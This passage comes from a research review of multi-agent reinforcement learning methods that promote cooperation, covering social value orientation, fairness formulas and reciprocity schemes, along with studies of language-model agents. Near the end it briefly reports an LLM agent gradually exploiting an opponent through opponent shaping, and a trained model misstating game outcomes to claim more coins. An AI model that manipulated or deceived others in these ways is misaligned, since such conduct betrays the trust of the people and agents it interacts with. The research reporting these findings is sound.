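Here r is the agent's own reward, r̄ is the mean reward of the others, and θ is the agent's SVO. The formula does not set a target for the agent to reach. When θ is 75°, the agent's own reward has a weight of 0.26 and the others' mean reward has a weight of 0.97. At 90°, the agent's own reward has a weight of 0.

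The change also alters what a 45° SVO means. In a pair, the new formula gives an agent with this SVO 7.1 points whether it earns 10 and its partner nothing or both earn 5. The original formula penalises the unequal split. At 45°, the original formula therefore favours equality while the new one favours the largest total, so results from one may not apply to the other.

Madhushani and colleagues used three two-player games and a five-player game about eating mushrooms, but neither Cleanup nor Harvest. They trained agents with SVOs from −15° (mildly competitive) to 75°, or to 90° in the mushroom game, and froze their policies. They then trained a selfish newcomer against these agents and tested it with partners it had never met. For comparison, they trained another newcomer against selfish agents. The average scores, on a scale where 1 is the best result by any tested agent, were:

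| Game | Trained with diverse SVOs | Trained with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

In Stag Hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates too, newcomers that trained with agents with diverse SVOs learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Newcomers that trained with selfish agents always defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents with different SVOs either always cooperated or always defected. Defecting is the best response to both, so the newcomer learned to defect every time, which works badly against partners that retaliate.

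The scores only weakly support diversity. Both newcomers in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defected, yet their scores differed by 0.04, which Madhushani and colleagues could not explain. The advantage in Stag Hunt is only half that size. The experiment does suggest that an agent needs partners whose behaviour depends on its own, as well as partners who vary in how much they cooperate.

### Unequal agents

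Aiming for equal rewards makes the most sense when all agents have the same opportunities. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tried a ten-agent version of Harvest in which an apple was worth 0.5 points to half the agents and 1.5 to the rest. This version uses the older beam, which temporarily removes its target from play.

With a 45° SVO, both types fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones. Removing a richer agent narrows the gap in rewards, so the formula rewarded attacks on agents that might have been cooperating. Inequity aversion failed in a different way in the same game, with the low-reward agents no longer moving at all.

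Their remedy is to judge each agent against its own past range:

adjusted total = (current total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

If one agent totals 5 in a range from 0 to 10 and another totals 15 in a range from 0 to 30, both score 0.5, so the formula treats them as equally well off. The adjustment also removes a flaw in the original angle. When fines push some totals below zero, the same negative angle can mean either that an agent is gaining while the others lose or the reverse.

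Demir and colleagues also gave some types of agent a stronger social term, and let agents share estimates of each other's totals when they met, so no agent needed constant access to everyone's rewards. With all three changes, the gap in time out of play disappeared and the apples lasted longer. But the researchers had to set the strength of the social term for each type by hand. An agent's past range is also only a rough guide to what it could earn, so an agent that has always done badly may look well off by its own standards.

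### Combining altruism with fairness

The altruists' split suggests that concern for others needs a separate concern for equality. Wei and colleagues combine the two in one formula, which for a pair of agents with positive returns is

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter α controls selfishness, and lowering ρ increases the preference for equality. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 1, returns of 16 and 0 are worth 8, the same as returns of 8 and 8. With ρ = 0.5, the unequal pair is worth 4. The formula uses the rewards that follow an action instead of those already received, so an agent that cleans gets credit for apples that appear later.

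In a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents in pairs with the combined preference learned to clean in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 for inequity-averse pairs. These pairs also earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs that shared their average reward. With a reliable beam, both agents cleaned in only 6 of 10 runs.

When the researchers varied the two settings in Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, and more concern for fairness spread the work and the apples more evenly. In Harvest, most of the improvement came from altruism. Concern for fairness had little effect in groups of five until the researchers made it extremely strong, and even then the agents overharvested. This makes sense because the agents can have equal shares even when they have ruined the crop. The main comparisons used only pairs of agents and did not include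 SVO agents, so they do not show which approach would do better in the usual groups of five.

### SVO in language models

Researchers can describe an SVO in a language model's prompt without changing any reward. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) did this with five copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash playing Port of Mars. Players in this game divide their time between scoring points and maintaining a shared settlement, and everyone loses if the settlement collapses.

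The five players had SVOs from −15° to 60°. The most competitive player spent about 3 units of time per round on the settlement and averaged 10 points, while the most altruistic spent about 7 units and averaged 4 points. The settlement survived in 81% of games and tended to collapse when the high-SVO players contributed less. The group thus depended on members who earned little, much like the altruistic populations in Cleanup, although here the prompts assigned the roles from the start.

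*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with people in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns either ending the game and keeping 75% of a shared pot or passing to let the pot grow. The models were given Social Value Orientation (SVO) profiles from human participants. Higher SVOs generally made the models less likely to end the game. The profiles also reduced the average error in matching human choices by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in another.

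The match was still often poor. In the version where both players get nothing if nobody stops, a player choosing at random came closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models did. The models' own SVOs were also unstable. When the researchers gave them the standard questionnaire without a profile, their answers changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the models can act out a stated preference without having a stable one of their own.

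## Rewarding agents for matching how others behave

An agent's SVO doesn't change with its companions' behavior, so selfish companions can exploit an agent with a high one. A reciprocal agent cooperates with those who cooperate and stops when they stop. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an intrinsic reward for matching how much another agent helps or harms others. They tested whether an agent trained only on its own extrinsic reward would start to cooperate when its companions reciprocated.

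### Tit-for-tat and its limits

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the other player's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod described in 1980. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (it starts by cooperating), clear (others can easily understand and adapt to it), provocable (it retaliates) and forgiving (it cooperates again once the other player does).

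Copying a companion's previous move would not work in Cleanup, because a single move, such as a step to the left, is neither cooperation nor defection. An agent also has four companions, and each may do a different amount of work.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) adapted tit-for-tat to games of many steps with a method called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). They tested it in Coins, a two-player game on a 5 by 5 board where coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Their combined score is highest when each player takes only coins of their own colour.

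An amTFT agent learns two policies before play begins: a selfish one and a cooperative one that maximises the sum of both players' rewards. It starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without the departure and adds the partner's gain from departing to a running debit. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

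In Coins, two purely cooperative agents earned 68 points each, two amTFT agents earned 63, and two selfish agents earned 2. Against a selfish partner, a purely cooperative agent earned 58 points less than a selfish agent would have, while an amTFT agent earned 16 less. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new selfish agents against fixed partners, the new agents exploited the pure cooperator but learned to cooperate with amTFT.

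### Innovators and imitators

Eccles and colleagues wanted a method that works with more than two players, allows degrees of cooperation and needs no policies prepared in advance. In their version of Cleanup and Harvest, one selfish agent, the innovator, trains alongside four imitators. Each imitator receives its extrinsic reward plus

intrinsic reward = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

where N is an agent's niceness, a score for how much its recent actions help or harm another agent's future reward. The score adds up the niceness n of each action so far, giving less weight to older ones:

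N = Σ γ^(t − i) × n(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here t is the current step, sᵢ and aᵢ are the agent's situation and action at step i, and γ is a number below 1.

The simpler of two versions uses a hand-coded measure of niceness. In Cleanup, n is 1 if an action removes waste and 0 otherwise. If γ is 0.9 and the innovator cleans on three successive steps, its niceness is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and an imitator that has not cleaned gets an intrinsic reward of −2.71² = −7.34. If neither cleans for the next ten steps, the innovator's niceness falls to 0.94 and the penalty to 0.89. The experiments used a γ of 0.95, so past actions counted for somewhat longer. The algorithm also rescales the penalty by its average size and multiplies it by a weight (0.1 in Cleanup).

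Because the formula squares the gap, an imitator that cleans more than the innovator loses as much as one that cleans less by the same amount. Imitators therefore have a reason to stop cleaning when the innovator stops, which makes them provocable.

Imitators could change how a selfish agent behaves. In the human scores that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues recorded in Cleanup, a player did best by defecting while all four companions cleaned. A selfish agent with four perfect imitators would lose that option, because they would defect too. It would have to choose between a group where everyone cleans and one where nobody does. Each player got more than three times as many apples when everyone cleaned, so the agent would do better by cleaning.

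### Learning what counts as nice

To hand-code a measure, the designer must know which actions help. Eccles and colleagues found no clear measure for Harvest, so they settled for counting the apples close to each apple eaten, up to three. Under this measure, an agent adds nothing to its niceness whether it eats the last apple in a patch or leaves it.

Their second version learns the measure with a "niceness network", which makes two estimates of an imitator's future reward. V(s) is the estimate given the innovator's situation, and Q(s, a) is the estimate given the innovator's action as well. The niceness of the action is the difference:

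n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If an imitator could expect 10 points given the innovator's situation, and 10.5 points once the innovator starts cleaning, starting to clean would have a niceness of 0.5.

The network learns from the innovator's actions and the imitator's rewards. The imitator then applies the same network to its own actions to measure how nice it has been. This works only if the players are symmetric, with the same actions, observations and payoffs. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view so that "my coin" looked the same to both players.

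The estimates are also unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes. To discourage an imitator from taking these actions, the training objective includes a policy-imitation term that penalises the KL divergence between the imitator's policy and an estimate of the innovator's. This term cannot replace the niceness reward. An imitator that only acquires the innovator's habits over many episodes does not respond to what the innovator does within an episode, so the innovator gets no feedback on its behaviour.

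Because V already includes the effect of what the innovator usually does, the niceness of the innovator's actions averages out to zero. An innovator that always did the same thing in a given situation would score zero there, whether it was cleaning the river or taking its partner's coins. Like the influence reward, this signal depends on behaviour that varies.

In Coins, the network did learn which actions were harmful. Over 100 episodes, it gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the wrong coin and almost zero to taking the right coin or none. It also gave negative scores to steps towards the other player's coins.

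### Results in the three games

In Coins, both kinds of imitator raised the pair's total reward above that of two selfish agents, and players took a larger share of their own coins.

In Cleanup, groups with imitators cleaned and earned far more than selfish groups. The learned version came close to the hand-coded one, although its imitators had to discover during training which actions helped. In a typical episode, the innovator occasionally went to clean and several imitators joined it. The agents shared the work fairly evenly, rather than splitting into workers and earners as the altruists did. Eccles and colleagues give the collective returns only as learning curves, so they can't be compared exactly with those of the influence and SVO agents.

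For Harvest, they also measured sustainability, the average point in the episode at which agents ate the apples. Eating at a steady rate throughout gives 0.5. Selfish groups scored 0.1 because they ate all the apples early. Groups with imitators also began to overharvest as they became better at finding apples, but later recovered. The hand-coded version recovered sooner and reached a higher return. Groups with the learned version came fairly close to ruining the crop.

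Eccles and colleagues then checked whether the imitators in Cleanup were responding to the innovator. They trained another network to predict every agent's actions and measured how strongly it linked each agent to the others. The link from innovator to imitator was 0.97 in the hand-coded version and 0.35 in the learned one, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents. This is strong evidence of reciprocity in the hand-coded version but much weaker evidence in the learned one, although 0.35 was still higher than the link from imitator to innovator (0.21) or between imitators (0.22).

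They also removed parts of the learned version in Cleanup. Groups with only the policy-imitation term did no better than selfish groups. Groups with only the niceness reward could still cooperate, but their results varied more from run to run.

### Whether a selfish agent comes to cooperate

When every agent has a prosocial reward, a high collective return shows that agents cooperate once they all value each other's apples, but not how they would fare alongside a selfish agent. The innovator's reward has no social term, so the innovator has a reason to clean only if cleaning brings it more apples. Its behaviour therefore tests whether reciprocity can make cooperation worthwhile for an agent that remains selfish.

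The innovator had learned to clean because the imitators made it worthwhile. When Eccles and colleagues filled a group with copies of an innovator that had trained with four imitators and continued training, the agents soon cleaned less and the collective return fell.

But four of the five agents in these groups had the intrinsic reward, so the experiment does not show that one imitator could get four selfish agents to cooperate. The designer must also choose the innovator in advance. Eccles and colleagues suggest training several imitators to match each other, which would be closer to conformity. The learned version also requires the innovator's states and actions, so the agents do not train fully independently.

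In Coins, the imitators did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT switches completely between two policies, which gives its partner a clearer response to learn from than an imitator that adjusts by degrees. They expect amTFT to struggle in Cleanup, however, because it has to simulate the game and needs a well-defined cooperative policy. The highest collective return in Cleanup comes from some agents cleaning while others eat, but this does not determine which agents should do which job.

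### Reciprocity from uncertain relationships

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trains reciprocal agents without choosing a leader or rewarding imitation. In each training episode, agents are placed in random groups and share rewards within their group in random proportions. Each agent receives only a noisy reading of who shares with whom, and some agents' readings are noisier than others'. An agent that cannot tell whether another agent shares rewards with it has to judge by how that agent behaves. After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game, without the sharing or the noise.

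In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents learned to defect every time. Baker's agents cooperated with each other and defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Uncertainty about how rewards were shared was important, because reciprocity never emerged when group members shared rewards equally and knew it. In a three-player version, agents usually defected against a player they had only watched defecting against someone else, which suggests that they kept track of reputations.

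The same training produced cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest, but agents that knew exactly how they shared rewards did just as well as agents that were uncertain. The cooperation in these games may therefore not have come from reciprocity.

Another approach is to train agents against a diverse set of co-players, as Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. The agents learned to use the history of play to adapt to each partner within an episode, which the researchers present as a scalable route to cooperation. Their method does not build the assumption that others are learning into the training algorithm, whereas *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) did.

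### Matching the group, and a comparison with people

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, replaced the leader with the group's average. Every agent in their version of Cleanup has the intrinsic reward

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is the amount of waste the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group average. The formula has the same shape as inequity aversion but compares work instead of earnings. The researchers drew α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and β from between 0.16 and 0.20. With values in the middle of these ranges, an agent loses 2.7 points for being one unit below the average and 0.18 for being one unit above it. They interpret this as a concern for reputation.

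They compared these agents with human groups. In one condition, players had different colours and could see how much each had contributed. In the other, all their companions looked the same and the display showed only their own contribution. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable. Both also shared the work by taking turns at the river instead of each looking after a stretch of it. Groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

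In their later account of the study, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that niceness matching would not predict the effect of anonymity, because an imitator responds to how nice others are, not to who they are. This argument is not decisive, because their own formula also uses only the average contribution. Anonymity affects their agents because the experiment corrupts the information about contributions, and the researchers did not test imitators under the same condition.

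They also found that by the end of training, the intrinsic reward was small compared with the reward from apples, and they conclude that it mainly helps the agents discover cleaning. But the penalty would also be small if agents kept cleaning to avoid it, so this finding does not show that they would keep cleaning without the penalty. The method is also limited because the designer has to specify that cleaning is the behaviour that counts, as in the hand-coded version of niceness.

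### Repaying help and harm

Zhou and colleagues, who criticised the influence reward for ignoring whether influence helps or harms, built agents called Reciprocators that keep a running account with another player. The balance goes up when the other player's action raises the Reciprocator's expected return, and down when the Reciprocator does the same for the other player. The intrinsic reward is

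balance × effect of the Reciprocator's action on the other player's expected return

If the balance is 3, the Reciprocator gets a reward of 1.5 for an action that raises the other player's expected return by 0.5. If the balance is −3, it gets the same reward for lowering that return by 0.5.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2, two selfish learners averaged −1.98. A selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator averaged −1.06, and the Reciprocator averaged −1.03. In Coins, a Reciprocator led a selfish learner to take more of its own coins, so both earned a positive reward.

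The effect was not always stable. The method measures an agent's influence by comparing each action with what the agent usually does. In another test with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish learner became so predictable that its measured influence fell towards zero. The Reciprocator then started to exploit it, the learner defected more, and the cycle began again. Niceness networks have a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested only these two games, both with two players. Reciprocators also need to see everyone's rewards.

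Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) extended reciprocity to larger groups in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward, and both adjust their rewards accordingly. If a defector gets 0 and its victim averages −3, the exchange leaves the defector with −3 and the victim with 0. The method produced high levels of cooperation in Coins with four agents and Harvest with twelve. However, it relies on truthful reports, and it changes the defector's reward directly, so it does not test whether an agent that remains selfish will cooperate.

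### Language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, but further training can undo the effect of that text. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models on their own rewards in three two-player games, and all of them became greedy. The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning update instead of the reward. The update favours actions that help the other player when recent play has gone better than expected for the agent, and actions that hurt the other player when it has gone worse.

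Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping, which accounts for how an agent's actions affect what others learn. An agent can also use shaping to exploit others. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a model reduced its cooperation to a level that still kept its opponent cooperating, then gradually moved to exploiting it almost completely.

In the hardest game that Piche and colleagues used, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, depending on private hands of rock, paper or scissors. They exchange messages before making their proposals. The average points per round were:

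| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward with shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared reward with selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal with reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal with selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal with shared reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards did best with each other but lost heavily to selfish models. The reciprocal models earned somewhat less joint reward with each other but lost less to selfish models, and they somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators.

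Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish models against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the learner sometimes misstated which hand had won and claimed more of the coins. It learned to cooperate against the reciprocal models, much as the innovator did in Cleanup. But two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play, and an attempt with a different family of models failed in all three runs.
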